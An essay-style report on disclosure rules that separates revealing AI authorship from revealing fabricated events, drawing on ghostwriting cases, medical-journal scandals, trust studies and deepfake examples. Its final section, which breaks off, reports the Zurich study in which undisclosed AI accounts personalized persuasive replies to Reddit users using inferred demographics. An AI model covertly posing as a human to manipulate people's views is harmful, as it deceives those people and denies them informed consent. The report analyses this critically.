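# Disclosing AI authorship and disclosing fabricated events: two targets for regulation

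## Two facts a disclosure rule can reveal

A disclosure rule requires whoever publishes something, or runs a system that talks to people, to tell the audience a fact they could not easily find out for themselves. Lawmakers and online platforms have written many such rules for artificial intelligence in recent years, mostly out of fear that people will use it to deceive. A rule can reveal that an AI wrote a text, even if the text is accurate, as when a town council publishes a correct report on its finances that a chatbot wrote. A rule can also reveal that an event never happened, even if no AI was involved, as when a photographer hires a crowd, sets fire to a car and sells the picture as news of a riot.

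AI authorship means that a machine, not a person, produced a text, image, recording or reply. A fabricated event is one that someone presents as real although it did not happen, whatever tool they use. Anyone drafting a disclosure rule has to decide which of these hidden facts accounts for the harm that deception does, and so which one the law should make people reveal.

### Four combinations

David Rand, a management professor at MIT, told MIT Sloan that much AI-made content misleads nobody and that much misleading content is made without AI. *Labeling AI-Generated Content* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2023), a policy brief Rand co-wrote, had already sorted online material into a grid by whether AI made it and whether it could mislead. Replacing "misleading or not" with "true or fabricated" gives four cells, and real cases of each are easy to find.

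Councils already use AI to help write accurate documents. West Berkshire Council in England has tried out software that transcribes the recording of a planning committee and drafts the minutes, which a council officer corrects before they go online (Rumens, *It only takes a minute*, 2025). The digital team at Britain's local government ministry is building a similar tool for frontline staff that turns conversations into draft case notes for officers to review and edit (MHCLG Digital, *Building Local Transcribe for local government*, 2026). In both cases a person checks the work, so the authorship is shared, which makes it hard to apply any rule that depends on whether "AI wrote it".

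In December 2025, an AI-made video appeared on Facebook in which a journalist from a nonexistent French news channel reported a fabricated coup led by a colonel. According to Nichol's *African leader fooled by fake report of French ‘coup’*, the video drew more than 16 million views before its maker took it down, and an African president was worried enough to contact Emmanuel Macron.

People could stage events long before they had AI. In 2014, a film of a Syrian boy dodging sniper fire to drag a girl to safety drew more than five million views online. The Norwegian director Lars Klevberg then admitted that he had scripted it and shot it in Malta with child actors. According to The Independent's *Footage of Syrian boy 'braving sniper fire' to rescue girl was faked*, the crew had deliberately presented it as reality to "spur debate". The remaining combination, human authorship and real events,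 is ordinary. An example is a clerk's own accurate minutes of a meeting.

| | Example | What people learn from a notice of AI authorship | What people learn from a notice of fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made, true | Planning minutes that software drafted | A machine drafted them; nothing about their accuracy | No notice applies, because the meeting happened |
| AI-made, fabricated | The French coup video | A machine made the pictures; nothing definite about a coup | There was no coup |
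| Human-made, fabricated | The film shot in Malta | No notice applies, because no AI took part | Actors played the boy, the girl and the rescue |
| Human-made, true | A clerk's own minutes | No notice applies | No notice applies |

A viewer who knows that a machine made the coup video can still wonder whether a synthetic presenter is reading real news, but knowing that there was no coup settles the question. Experiments are needed to determine what viewers actually infer from an AI label. The difference is greater for the Malta film, because a rule about AI authorship would not have required Klevberg to disclose anything. It might even have made the hoax more convincing. Wittenberg and colleagues warned in the same brief of a possible "implied authenticity effect", in which people who are used to seeing labels on AI content assume that unlabeled content is genuine.

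The grid's categories are not sharp, because truth belongs to claims rather than pictures, and an AI image can illustrate a true claim. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) needed social media posts that paired AI images with true claims for the labeling experiment in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*. They could not find enough, so they took false posts with AI images and rewrote the captions to make the claims true. This is weak evidence that such posts are rare, because the researchers searched fact-checking sites, which seldom cover posts that nobody doubted.

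Some writing does not fit the grid because it reports no event and is neither true nor false. An ordinance is one example. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) reports that Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, gave ChatGPT another county's proposed rules on data centers and told it to rewrite them for Kingsland. A notice of AI authorship could apply to the resulting ordinance, but a notice of fabrication could not.

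### Deception, and facts that matter

Both kinds of rule claim to protect people from deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Under this definition, deception requires both an intention to deceive and success in doing so.

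Lying differs from deceiving in two ways. On the traditional account, to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. Lying therefore requires a statement, but someone can deceive without one, for instance by packing a suitcase as though for a holiday to trap a thief. The photographer who posts the staged riot with no caption may likewise deceive people without lying. A lie also doesn't have to be believed, whereas deception happens only if someone forms a false belief.

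People can also deceive with the truth. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks. Her answer is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this paltering. A council could do the same by publishing only the accurate figures that flatter it, with or without a chatbot. A rule against fabricated events would not apply, because everything the council published would have happened.

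False beliefs also arise by accident. Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers hold that deception must be intentional, and on this view Steffi has misled Paul but not deceived him. The same is true of an officer who fails to notice that the software has added a vote to the minutes that nobody took. Readers of the minutes believe in a fabricated event, but on this view nobody has deceived them.

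Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, however, allowed in a 1977 paper that people can deceive unintentionally, and also by omission, as when someone lets another person go on believing something false. Their critics answer that keeping a person ignorant is not the same as causing that person to believe something false. The distinction matters for hidden AI authorship, because a reader of the council's report who never thinks about who wrote it is merely ignorant, while one who assumes an officer did is mistaken. Under the traditional definition, the council has deceived the mistaken reader only if it meant to produce that belief.

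Many false beliefs do no damage, so the law uses the word "material" to pick out those that count. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1983), which polices deceptive business practices, calls a claim, omission or practice material if it is likely to affect a consumer's choice of a product or conduct toward it. More broadly, a fact is material if it would change what a reasonable person believes or does. Borrowing an example from an earlier case, the commission said that a baker who sells American-made Danish pastry does not legally deceive the few people who may think it all comes from Denmark, because that belief is unreasonable. It also noted that an omission is not deceptive merely because consumers would have benefited from the information.

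The commission defines deception more loosely than philosophers do. It considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. The practice need not have misled anyone, and the commission does not list intent to deceive as an element. A company can therefore break American law on "deceptive" practices without deceiving anyone in the philosophical sense, which is how this report uses the word except when discussing the statute.

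A false report of bridge damage shows how materiality applies to the two hidden facts. After a small earthquake in northwest England in December 2025, a picture circulated that seemed to show serious damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail stopped trains for about an hour and a half while inspectors checked the bridge, and 32 services ran late (1News, 2025). In a written answer reproduced on Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), the transport minister Lord Hendy confirmed that AI had made the image and said Network Rail had treated it like any other unconfirmed report. Network Rail stopped the trains because of the supposed damage, and a skilled forger using ordinary photo software would have caused the same delay. Knowing that AI made the picture would have helped Network Rail only as a clue to whether the bridge was sound.

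AI authorship can be material in its own right, for example to someone who has paid for a letter in a particular person's words. But one has to show this case by case, and cannot infer it from the harm that fakes do.

### Trigger and message

Every disclosure rule has a trigger, the condition that brings content or conduct under the rule, and a message, which is what the audience must then be told. The two often don't match, so a rule triggered by a false appearance may not require a statement that the appearance is false. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, content counts as a deep fake only if it "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful", yet the Act requires only a notice that the content was artificially generated or manipulated.

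As of March 2025, according to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, YouTube asked users to disclose realistic videos that they had meaningfully altered or synthesized, with or without AI, and labeled them "Altered or synthetic content". This rule covered more than AI, but the label still described how the video was made. YouTube also had a "Captured with a camera" label, which it showed when a file's embedded records confirmed an authentic recording. The Malta film would have earned that label if Klevberg's equipment had kept such records, because a camera did capture it. The label would have been true, but viewers would not have learned from it that the boy was an actor.

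X's rule, by contrast, targeted "misleading media" that could cause widespread confusion or serious harm, including both synthetic footage and real footage taken out of context.

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes process labels from harm labels. A process label tells viewers how the content was made; one in the paper stated that an image was "generated using artificial intelligence". A harm label tells them that the content may mislead or is false; one in the paper warned that an image "could mislead people". This warning describes only a risk, so viewers of a staged riot would still have to find out whether the riot took place, which is what they most need to know.

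There are practical reasons to accept a mismatch. It can be hard to establish that an event never happened, and a platform that says so invites disputes over its judgment. Detecting AI involvement may be easier and less contentious, as the 2023 brief points out, and people who distrust fact-checkers may accept a neutral note about process. The French case shows the drawback. Macron complained that Facebook had at first refused to remove the coup video, and *France's Macron Upset With Facebook* (Abo Marq, 2025), citing France 24, reported that the video carried only a label about possible digital creation. A worried head of state could not have learned from that label that the French government was still in place.

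### Three questions about harm

Complaints about concealment often combine three questions that have different answers and need different evidence. The questions are easy to separate in Kingsland, where the city council unanimously passed an ordinance that ChatGPT had drafted. *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a council member who did not know who had put the text together but thought it was "really good work".

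Nobody has tested whether the council would have voted differently had it known what was concealed. Researchers can study the general question by giving two groups the same text, telling only one group where it came from, and comparing what the groups then think or do. If the groups respond alike, the hidden fact was not material to that decision, even if people say afterward that they would have liked to know.

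The ordinance seems not to have left the council member with a false belief, at least about its author, because the member admitted not knowing who wrote it. A colleague who silently assumed that a lawyer had drafted it would have held a false belief, though perhaps one with no effect on the vote. The French video was worse in this respect because it gave viewers a false belief about who governed a country. Its sixteen million views don't show how many people thought there had been a coup. To find out, a researcher has to ask viewers what they believe and compare their answers with what happened.

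The philosopher Thomas Carson gives one reason to think concealment can wrong people even when it changes no minds and leaves no false beliefs. On his account, a liar guarantees that a statement is true, invites others to rely on it and betrays their trust, all of which can happen even when the listener sees through the lie. Similarly, the FTC holds that a seller who makes first contact through a deceptive practice may have broken American consumer law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying.

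Carson's reasoning fits the photographer who presents a staged riot as news but deceives nobody. It fits the council that did not disclose much less well, because the council guaranteed nothing about who did the writing. To show that the council wronged its readers, one would have to argue that people are owed the origin of what they read, regardless of the effects of knowing it. Wittenberg and colleagues say there may be "inherent value" in making origins known, but they do not argue for it, and no experiment on labels could settle the question.

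## Ghostwriting and when a hidden author deceives

Long before software could write, people signed words that others had written. Some of these arrangements bother nobody and others have ended in lawsuits, so they are useful for working out what makes a hidden author deceptive.

A person who signs a text can be making as many as five claims. Suppose a professor signs a journal article recommending a drug. Her readers may believe that she wrote the sentences and that she will answer for them if they prove wrong. They may assume that she did the work behind the article, such as analyzing a trial, and that she had any experiences it describes, such as treating the patients. They may also believe that she is independent of the company that sells the drug.

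Any of these claims can be false while the rest are true. A professor who ran the trial, stands by every word and takes no company money may still have paid someone to write the article. Her readers would be wrong about who wrote it, but few would mind, because they came for her findings. A hidden author deceives readers in a way that matters only when they rely on the false claim, and which claims they rely on depends on the kind of text.

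### Speeches, memoirs and essays

After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, Ronald Reagan gave a televised address that a speechwriter, Peggy Noonan, had drafted. Presidents have employed speechwriters for generations and the public knows it, so the arrangement misled few listeners. Listeners rely on the president's willingness to answer for the words. If a president promises a tax cut, voters can hold him to it whether he, a speechwriter or a chatbot wrote the promise. But if the speech described a visit to a widow that never took place, the president would be making a false claim about his own experience, even if he had written the line himself.

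Readers of a celebrity memoir mostly want to read about the celebrity's experiences. J. R. Moehringer ghostwrote the tennis player Andre Agassi's *Open* (2009), and his name is not on the cover, but the life it describes is Agassi's. James Frey wrote *A Million Little Pieces* (2003) himself, but in 2006 the website The Smoking Gun revealed that he had invented or exaggerated much of this memoir of addiction, including a jail term of nearly three months. His publisher settled the resulting lawsuits by offering refunds to readers who swore they would not have bought the book had they known. Agassi's readers probably would not say the same about learning that Moehringer wrote *Open*.

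A teacher usually knows the subject of a student's essay already. She reads the essay as evidence of what the student can do, so she relies on the student having done the reading and composed the argument. An essay by someone else deceives her even if it is accurate and well argued, whether the student used a chatbot or paid a graduate. England made it a crime to sell essays to students in 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. How much the deception matters depends on what the assignment tests. If a chemistry student ran an experiment and let software write the report, the teacher is wrong about who wrote the sentences, but that matters little if the marks are for the experiment.

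Teachers also sign feedback and letters to parents. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) points out that a teacher who writes to parents speaks for the school and is accountable for the assessment in the message. Parents rely on a teacher having judged their child's work. They lose little if AI only phrased her judgment, but if AI did the judging, they are wrong about what they most wanted to know.

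### Briefs for people who represent themselves

A "pro se" litigant is someone who goes to court without a lawyer. American judges read these litigants' papers generously because they assume the litigants had no professional help. But sometimes a lawyer drafts the papers and leaves the client to file them alone.

In *Duran v. Carris* (2001), the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit condemned a lawyer's ghostwriting. Harry Snow had helped his former client, Arthur Duran, write an appeal brief but did not sign it. The judges objected that Duran would get the lenient reading meant for people without lawyers and that Snow would escape responsibility for his advice. They called the arrangement a misrepresentation to the court, admonished Snow, and required lawyers in that circuit to sign any appeal brief they ghostwrote from then on.

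The American Bar Association's *Undisclosed Legal Assistance to Pro Se Litigants* (2007) reached the opposite conclusion. It held that hidden legal help is "not material to the merits of the litigation", so a lawyer may give it without telling the court unless a local rule says otherwise. The ethics committee reasoned that if the help is good, the judge will recognize a lawyer's work and have no unclear passages to read generously, and if it is bad, the litigant has gained nothing. The committee also did not think the lawyer dishonest, because a lawyer who signs nothing has made no statement to the court, unless the client claims to have had no help and that claim can be traced to the lawyer.

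The argument about leniency works only if reading generously means deciphering unclear prose. The committee relied on a commentator who took this view and said that a complaint lacking an essential fact should fail no matter who wrote it. If judges also give pro se litigants the benefit of the doubt on substance, a hidden lawyer can gain an advantage by writing plainly. The argument about honesty does little to address the Tenth Circuit's concern about responsibility, because the judges objected that Snow had signed nothing.

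The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, took a middle position in *In re Fengling Liu* (2011). Liu, a lawyer, had helped clients draft petitions without disclosing it, mainly so they could meet a thirty-day deadline. The court reprimanded her for other failings but found no misconduct in the ghostwriting, because no rule required her to disclose it, the petitions were too simple to confuse anyone, and she had not sought an unfair advantage. It cited a 2010 survey of 24 states that had addressed the question. Ten allowed undisclosed ghostwriting, three allowed it if the papers mentioned a lawyer's help, and ten forbade it. The court also pointed out, as the ethics opinions had not, that a judge who does not know which lawyer helped write a brief cannot tell whether to step aside from the case.

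The Second Circuit has since adopted a rule requiring litigants to state at the top of a paper if an attorney drafted all or a substantial part of it, according to its *How To Appeal As A Pro Se Party*. They need not name the attorney unless the court orders it. Judges can learn from the notice when leniency may be misplaced, but not whom to hold responsible or whether they themselves have a conflict of interest.

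The instructions do not mention AI, which now drafts many such papers. *The New Pro Se* (2026) analyzes about 2.8 million federal civil filings and finds that the share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 11.33% before generative AI tools became widespread to 16.94% afterward. For civil rights and certain other statutory cases, it estimates from writing style that a net 13.9% of complaints not written on standard forms are consistent with AI drafting, measured against a baseline of older complaints. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI-assisted writing in more than a third of this year's civil suits in two California counties, excluding debt collection.

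Chatbots weaken the bar association's assumption that good legal help is evident in a filing, because they can write a fluent complaint with many citations but a poor legal argument. A judge who mistakes that complaint for a lawyer's work might deny a generous reading to someone who never had a lawyer, which is the reverse of the error the Tenth Circuit feared. A notice of AI authorship could prevent this mistake, so the disclosure may be material here.

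The worry about responsibility mostly disappears, because a chatbot has no law license and its use doesn't conceal another person. The litigant who files the paper should be held accountable. Florida has taken this approach in response to invented court cases. LaGrone (2026), in *Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse*, reports that lawyers and self-represented litigants there will have to certify that what they cite exists and is accurate.

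### Medical articles and their sponsors

Doctors read medical journals partly to learn what independent experts think of a treatment. The editors of *PLoS Medicine* wrote in *Ghostwriting* (2009) that readers expect the academics named on a paper to have done the work and written it up from their own expertise. The journal and *The New York Times* had just persuaded a court to unseal evidence that drug companies were exploiting that expectation.

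The evidence came from lawsuits by more than 14,000 plaintiffs who developed breast cancer while taking Prempro, Wyeth's hormone therapy for menopause. Fugh-Berman (2010) described some 1,500 documents from the litigation in *The Haunting of Medical Journals*. She had been a paid expert witness in the lawsuits but was not paid for the article.

Wyeth worked with a company called DesignWrite, whose staff wrote a first draft and sent it to Wyeth for comments. Once Wyeth had approved a version, they sent it to an academic who would appear as the author. They then added any comments the academic had and helped submit the paper. DesignWrite charged $25,000 for each of four reports on clinical trials of low-dose Prempro. In 1997 Wyeth assigned it 20 review articles, which survey existing research, at $20,000 each. Fugh-Berman found no evidence that the academics were paid for signing. Some insisted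 on contributing, and one was puzzled and asked whether the role was really that of an "editor".

The reviews' messages suited Wyeth. One from 1998 said that the data "fail to provide definitive evidence" of a link between hormone therapy and breast cancer. Others suggested that estrogen might protect against Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease or wrinkles. American regulators had not approved Wyeth's drugs for these uses, so the company could not legally promote them for those purposes. In 2002 a large randomized trial, the Women's Health Initiative, showed that hormone therapy raised the risk of breast cancer and stroke and did not prevent heart disease.

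Signing such a review could involve false claims about who wrote it, who did the work and whether the judgment was independent. Doctors relied most on that independence. The 1998 sentence about breast cancer was hedged, and an honest expert might have written it at the time, but readers were mistaken about whose judgment it was. If the professor had reached the same view alone and hired a freelancer to phrase it, few people would have complained. DesignWrite told Wyeth that clinicians relied heavily on journal articles for credible information about products. The documents are much weaker evidence of how many prescriptions resulted. Fugh-Berman says only that gynecologists' lasting faith in hormone therapy "may be" the result of decades of such influence.

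Hiding a sponsor and distorting data are separate problems, although the same company may do both. According to a 2003 DesignWrite email, Wyeth's marketing team wanted the metabolic results left out of the main paper on a new hormone combination because they would make the paper useless for promotion. Printing DesignWrite's name on the paper would have told readers who drafted it, but they still would not have had the results.

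The litigation over rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx and withdrew in 2004, makes the separation clearer. MM+M (2008), a trade magazine, reported on two articles in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that drew on the court documents. According to the journal, unacknowledged authors working for commercial firms had often written articles about the drug. Merck replied that the reports "are false, misleading or lack context". One of the articles checked 96 publications on rofecoxib and found that 22 of 24 clinical trial reports disclosed Merck's financial support, but only 36 of 72 reviews disclosed either Merck's sponsorship or whether Merck had paid the author.

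The other article, *Reporting mortality findings in trials of rofecoxib for Alzheimer disease* (2008), examined how Merck handled its data. In April 2001 the company's internal analysis of two trials found 34 deaths among 1,069 patients on the drug and 12 among 1,078 on a placebo. The published papers listed deaths but included no statistical tests of them, and concluded that patients tolerated the drug well.

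Readers of trial reports on rofecoxib could usually see that Merck had funded the work. This might have made them wary, but it could not have shown them that the death rate had nearly tripled. Naming the sponsor can correct a false belief that a study was independent, but readers need the missing data to correct distorted results.

A company could use DesignWrite's process today with a chatbot instead of the contractor. An "AI-generated" label would disclose who wrote the sentences, the fact doctors cared about least, but would still leave the sponsor hidden. It might even shift suspicion from the company to the software.

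### Personal messages and the penalty for admitting AI use

Much of a personal message's value to the recipient can depend on who wrote it. The Blockchain Research Lab's *New Research on the Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2026) compares AI-written dating messages to Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac* (1897), in which Cyrano writes love letters for the tongue-tied Christian. The paper also cites a survey in which 26% of single Americans had used AI to help with their dating lives. Ghostwritten messages like these persuade because the reader takes their eloquence as evidence of the sender's mind and feelings. A printed greeting card doesn't create that belief because everyone knows the sender only chose it.

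Experiments support this. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, Rubin, Li and colleagues showed people AI-generated empathic replies, attributing some to humans and others to AI (*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, 2025). Participants found the replies more empathic when they thought a human had written them. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* recounts that the more these participants believed AI had edited a "human" reply, the less empathic they found it.

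Labeling a text as AI-written can have a modest effect on how people judge it. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, researchers gave 1,050 people medical advice under one of three labels. Participants rated "human" advice as more empathic than "AI" advice by 0.27 standard deviations, usually considered a small difference. They rated "human + AI" advice 0.26 lower than "human" advice, so adding a human to the AI label did not help. The label did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand.

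Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins also found a penalty for both wholly AI-written and AI-assisted messages, in a preregistered experiment with 547 people. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, however, describes an experiment in which people felt more heard after AI replies than after human ones, unless they believed an AI had replied. With accurate labels, people felt equally heard after AI and human replies. Hiding the AI would therefore have made recipients feel more heard, but left them with a false belief about who had replied.

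Reactions to AI use also depend on the task. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* summarizes six studies, led by Scott Claessens, of nearly 4,000 British participants, who judged people who used AI more harshly than people who did the task themselves. The difference was greatest for love letters, apologies and wedding vows, and smaller for tasks like writing computer code, where the result counts for more than the effort.

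One explanation is that a personal message signals what the sender feels. Finding words for a feeling takes effort, and people who don't have the feeling are less likely to make that effort. With AI help, someone who merely knows that an apology is due can send the same letter as someone who is sorry. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) found that recipients learned less about the sender's moral character from messages labeled as AI-assisted, and rated the sender as less warm.

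In interviews for *From Content to Strategy* (2026), by contrast, most participants saw a partner's or relative's use of AI as a sign of effort, and only a few called it insincere. One nearly cried when she discovered that her mother had asked a chatbot how to talk to her. All the participants had used AI for such advice themselves, which may have made them more forgiving. The mother had also used the chatbot partly for advice, which she still had to put to use herself.

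The penalty also applies at work. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, on how admitting AI use affects trust. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that, in these experiments, students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors' trust in a firm fell by 18% when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. Softer wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread or that a human had checked the output, did not prevent the drop. Even participants who often used AI themselves had less trust in people who admitted using it.

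Being exposed by someone else reduced trust even more than confessing did. This gives people a reason to be honest only if exposure is likely enough. Call the trust lost by admitting AI use *a*, the larger loss from exposure *e*, and the chance of exposure *p*. Someone who hides AI use loses *p* × *e* on average, which is less than the loss from admitting it whenever *p* is smaller than *a*/*e*. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as admission, a person who cares only about being trusted will hide AI use when the chance of getting caught is below one half.

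Readers are probably far less likely to suspect a hidden author in an ordinary message. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) found that recipients form overly positive impressions of the people who write to them, even though AI use is widespread. Detection is unlikely to solve this, since the Stanford researchers who studied lawsuits expect AI text to become harder to identify. Guilt may discourage some of this deception. In five experiments that PsyPost describes, people felt guiltier when they imagined sending AI-written messages to loved ones than when they imagined writing the messages themselves. But guilt does not always lead people to disclose AI use. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* cites earlier work in which people felt little ownership of AI-generated text and still declared themselves its authors.

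A rule that relies on self-reporting therefore puts honest people at a disadvantage, since others can avoid the loss of trust by not disclosing. Schilke and Reimann found the same drop in trust whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. The drop may fade as AI use becomes ordinary, though the researchers, writing for the University of Arizona, call this unclear. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (2026), a study of news readers, compared no disclosure, a single line and a detailed account, and concluded that only some disclosures reduce trust. About two-thirds of the participants preferred the detailed version.

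A drop in trust does not by itself show that disclosure is a mistake. If a widow values a letter of condolence because she thinks her friend struggled over it, learning that he spent ten seconds on it corrects a belief that mattered to her. The designer who admits to proofreading with AI has more reason to complain about losing trust. Clients who trust that designer less seem to suspect something worse than what they were told, so a true disclosure may leave them more mistaken than if the designer had said nothing.

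### Whether it matters that no person meant the words

Someone might accept all this and still object that a chatbot is unlike any human ghostwriter. Noonan presumably grieved for the *Challenger* crew, and Cyrano loved the woman he wrote to. When a chatbot writes "I am so sorry for your loss", nobody is sorry as the sentence is written. On this view, an AI-written message is empty in a way that a ghostwritten one is not, and people should always be told that an AI wrote it.

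The usual reply is that the person who signs still answers for the words. A president means a speech by choosing to give it, and a friend can mean a chatbot's suggested sentence by reading it, agreeing with it and sending it. The Florida certification relies on the same idea, as does the EU AI Act's exemption for published text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. Cyrano's case doesn't support the objection well either. He meant every word, but the woman was still deceived because she thought the feelings were those of Christian, who signed the letters, so what mattered was whether the signer had the feelings he expressed.

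The reply holds only if the signer has adopted the words. A manager who lets software answer condolence emails without reading them has not meant any of the replies, although the firm may still be legally bound by promises the replies contain. For a contract or a court filing, it is enough that someone can be held to the words, but the signer of an apology must also mean it.

A signer who means every word may still leave the recipient worse informed. If a friend sincerely sends a widow a condolence written by a chatbot, he has told the truth about his feelings, but she can no longer tell him from someone who felt nothing. A human ghostwriter would cause the same problem, but few people could ever afford one, so most recipients of a good letter were right to credit the sender. Now that almost anyone can have a letter written for free, recipients who credit the sender will be wrong much more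 often.

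## Fabricated events, made with or without AI

People can know exactly who told them about a fabricated event and still be wrong about what happened. A widow who thinks her friend wrote a chatbot's condolences is mistaken about her friend instead.

A fabricated event has three parts. Someone supplies a depiction or an account, such as a photograph, a film clip or a paragraph of testimony. The setting presents it as fact, as a news bulletin or a witness statement does. Finally, the event did not occur. In the Malta film, the crew passed off their footage as real, but no boy had rescued anyone.

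Acknowledged fiction and opinion don't count as fabricated events because each lacks one part of the definition. A novel describes events that never happened, but the cover tells readers so. A columnist who writes that the mayor is ruining the city may be wrong, but she is expressing an opinion rather than reporting an event.

Impersonation creates a false belief about who is speaking, and it often accompanies a fabricated event. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) studied 112 fact checks of content that AI had made or may have made. Most of the content either impersonated someone or showed an invented scene. Many clips showed a prominent politician announcing a policy that the government had never adopted. Under the definition used here, such a clip both impersonates someone and fabricates an event, because viewers are wrong about who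 spoke and about whether anyone made the announcement.

### Captions, cuts and satire

In May 2024, a video spread through right-wing spaces online in which Rachael Maskell, a British Labour MP, told a crowd that the country must "keep going" with mass migration. It looked like an AI fake because her mouth didn't seem to match her words. According to Verdict, the video was real but came from a 2015 rally in support of refugees, and people were passing it off as recent. A test for AI would have found nothing wrong with it, but the posts led viewers to believe in a recent speech that never took place. Checks for fabrication therefore have to cover the event the audience is led to believe in, which may not be the one the camera recorded.

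Editing real footage can also fabricate events. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, an essay by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a video in which the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi appears to say that his opponent, Narendra Modi, would win the 2024 election. Gandhi had said that Modi would not win, and someone had cut out the "not". Another editor slowed down a speech by Kamala Harris so that she falsely appeared to slur her words.

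Most cuts don't do this, and some are hard to classify. James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas in 2026, once said that the southern border should have a "giant welcome mat out front, and a lock on the door". PolitiFact reports that his critics have often left out the part about the lock. He did say the words they quote, so the remark is real, and the deception resembles paltering. One could argue, though, that half a sentence is a different statement, which he never made. The Gandhi cut is easier to judge because it reversed his meaning.

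Talarico's Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, went further. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) describes a Paxton ad in which a realistic AI version of Talarico delivers remarks the real Talarico had made, recombined and sometimes out of context. Talarico never gave that performance. The fabrication may not be material if voters come away with an accurate idea of what he has said. It becomes material if recombining the remarks changes their meaning, or if voters think he chose to campaign on them.

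The reverse case is a false picture of a true event. After American forces seized Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, in January 2026, AI images of him in custody circulated. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues mention that his clothes did not match those in verified pictures. Maduro really was in custody, and few people would care what he wore, so the images did not fabricate an event in any way that mattered. They would have done so if they had shown soldiers beating him. They were still false evidence, because someone who doubted the capture might have taken them as proof of it, and a notice of AI authorship would have been the right correction.

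In April 2023, on the day Joe Biden announced that he would run again, the Republican National Committee released an ad made from AI images. It showed an imagined second Biden term, with an attack on Taiwan, failing banks and soldiers patrolling San Francisco. A small on-screen notice disclosed that AI had made the imagery. The ad did not fabricate an event because its "what if" framing presented the scenes as a possible future, and the notice about AI added little to that. Viewers would have understood the ad the same way if the committee had filmed the scenes with extras. But if someone cut out the picture of the soldiers and posted it as news, the same image would become a fabricated event.

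Whether satire misleads people also depends on its context. In January 2026 Senator John Cornyn of Texas posted an AI video of his primary rival Wesley Hunt as a "show dog". The Texas Tribune (2026) noted that it had no disclosure, but hardly anyone could have taken it literally. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that political consultants, influencers and other creators often make their use of AI obvious or flattering to limit the legal and reputational risks. But satire can mislead people when it is reposted in a different context. In 2024 Donald Trump shared pictures of women in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts, some of them AI-made images from a post labeled as satire. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the pictures in Trump's post implied that Taylor Swift's fans were flocking to his rallies.

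Attack ads that exaggerate with realistic pictures are harder to classify. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) describes a 2026 midterm ad that showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton above the slogan "Clinton Lover. Trump Hater." Some voters might take the image for a real photograph, even if the ad's makers could call it a metaphor. Whether it is a fabricated event depends on what a reasonable viewer would think had happened.

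### The Zurich experiment

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. They award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to join these debates. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas.

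According to its draft, *Can AI Change Your View* (2025), the team randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the "generic" condition, the AI models saw only the post. In the "personalized" condition, they also saw the age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics of the post's author, as guessed by another model from the author's earlier posts and comments. In the "community aligned" condition, the team used a model it had trained on past comments that had won deltas. The software drafted 16 replies to each post, had a model judge them in a knockout tournament, and posted the winner after a short delay. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

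The team had 478 observations after excluding posts that users had deleted. Personalized comments earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and community-aligned ones 9%, compared with 3% for human commenters. The 137 deltas for all 1,783 comments come to about 8%, lower than the rate for any of the three conditions, probably because the draft's rates exclude the deleted posts.

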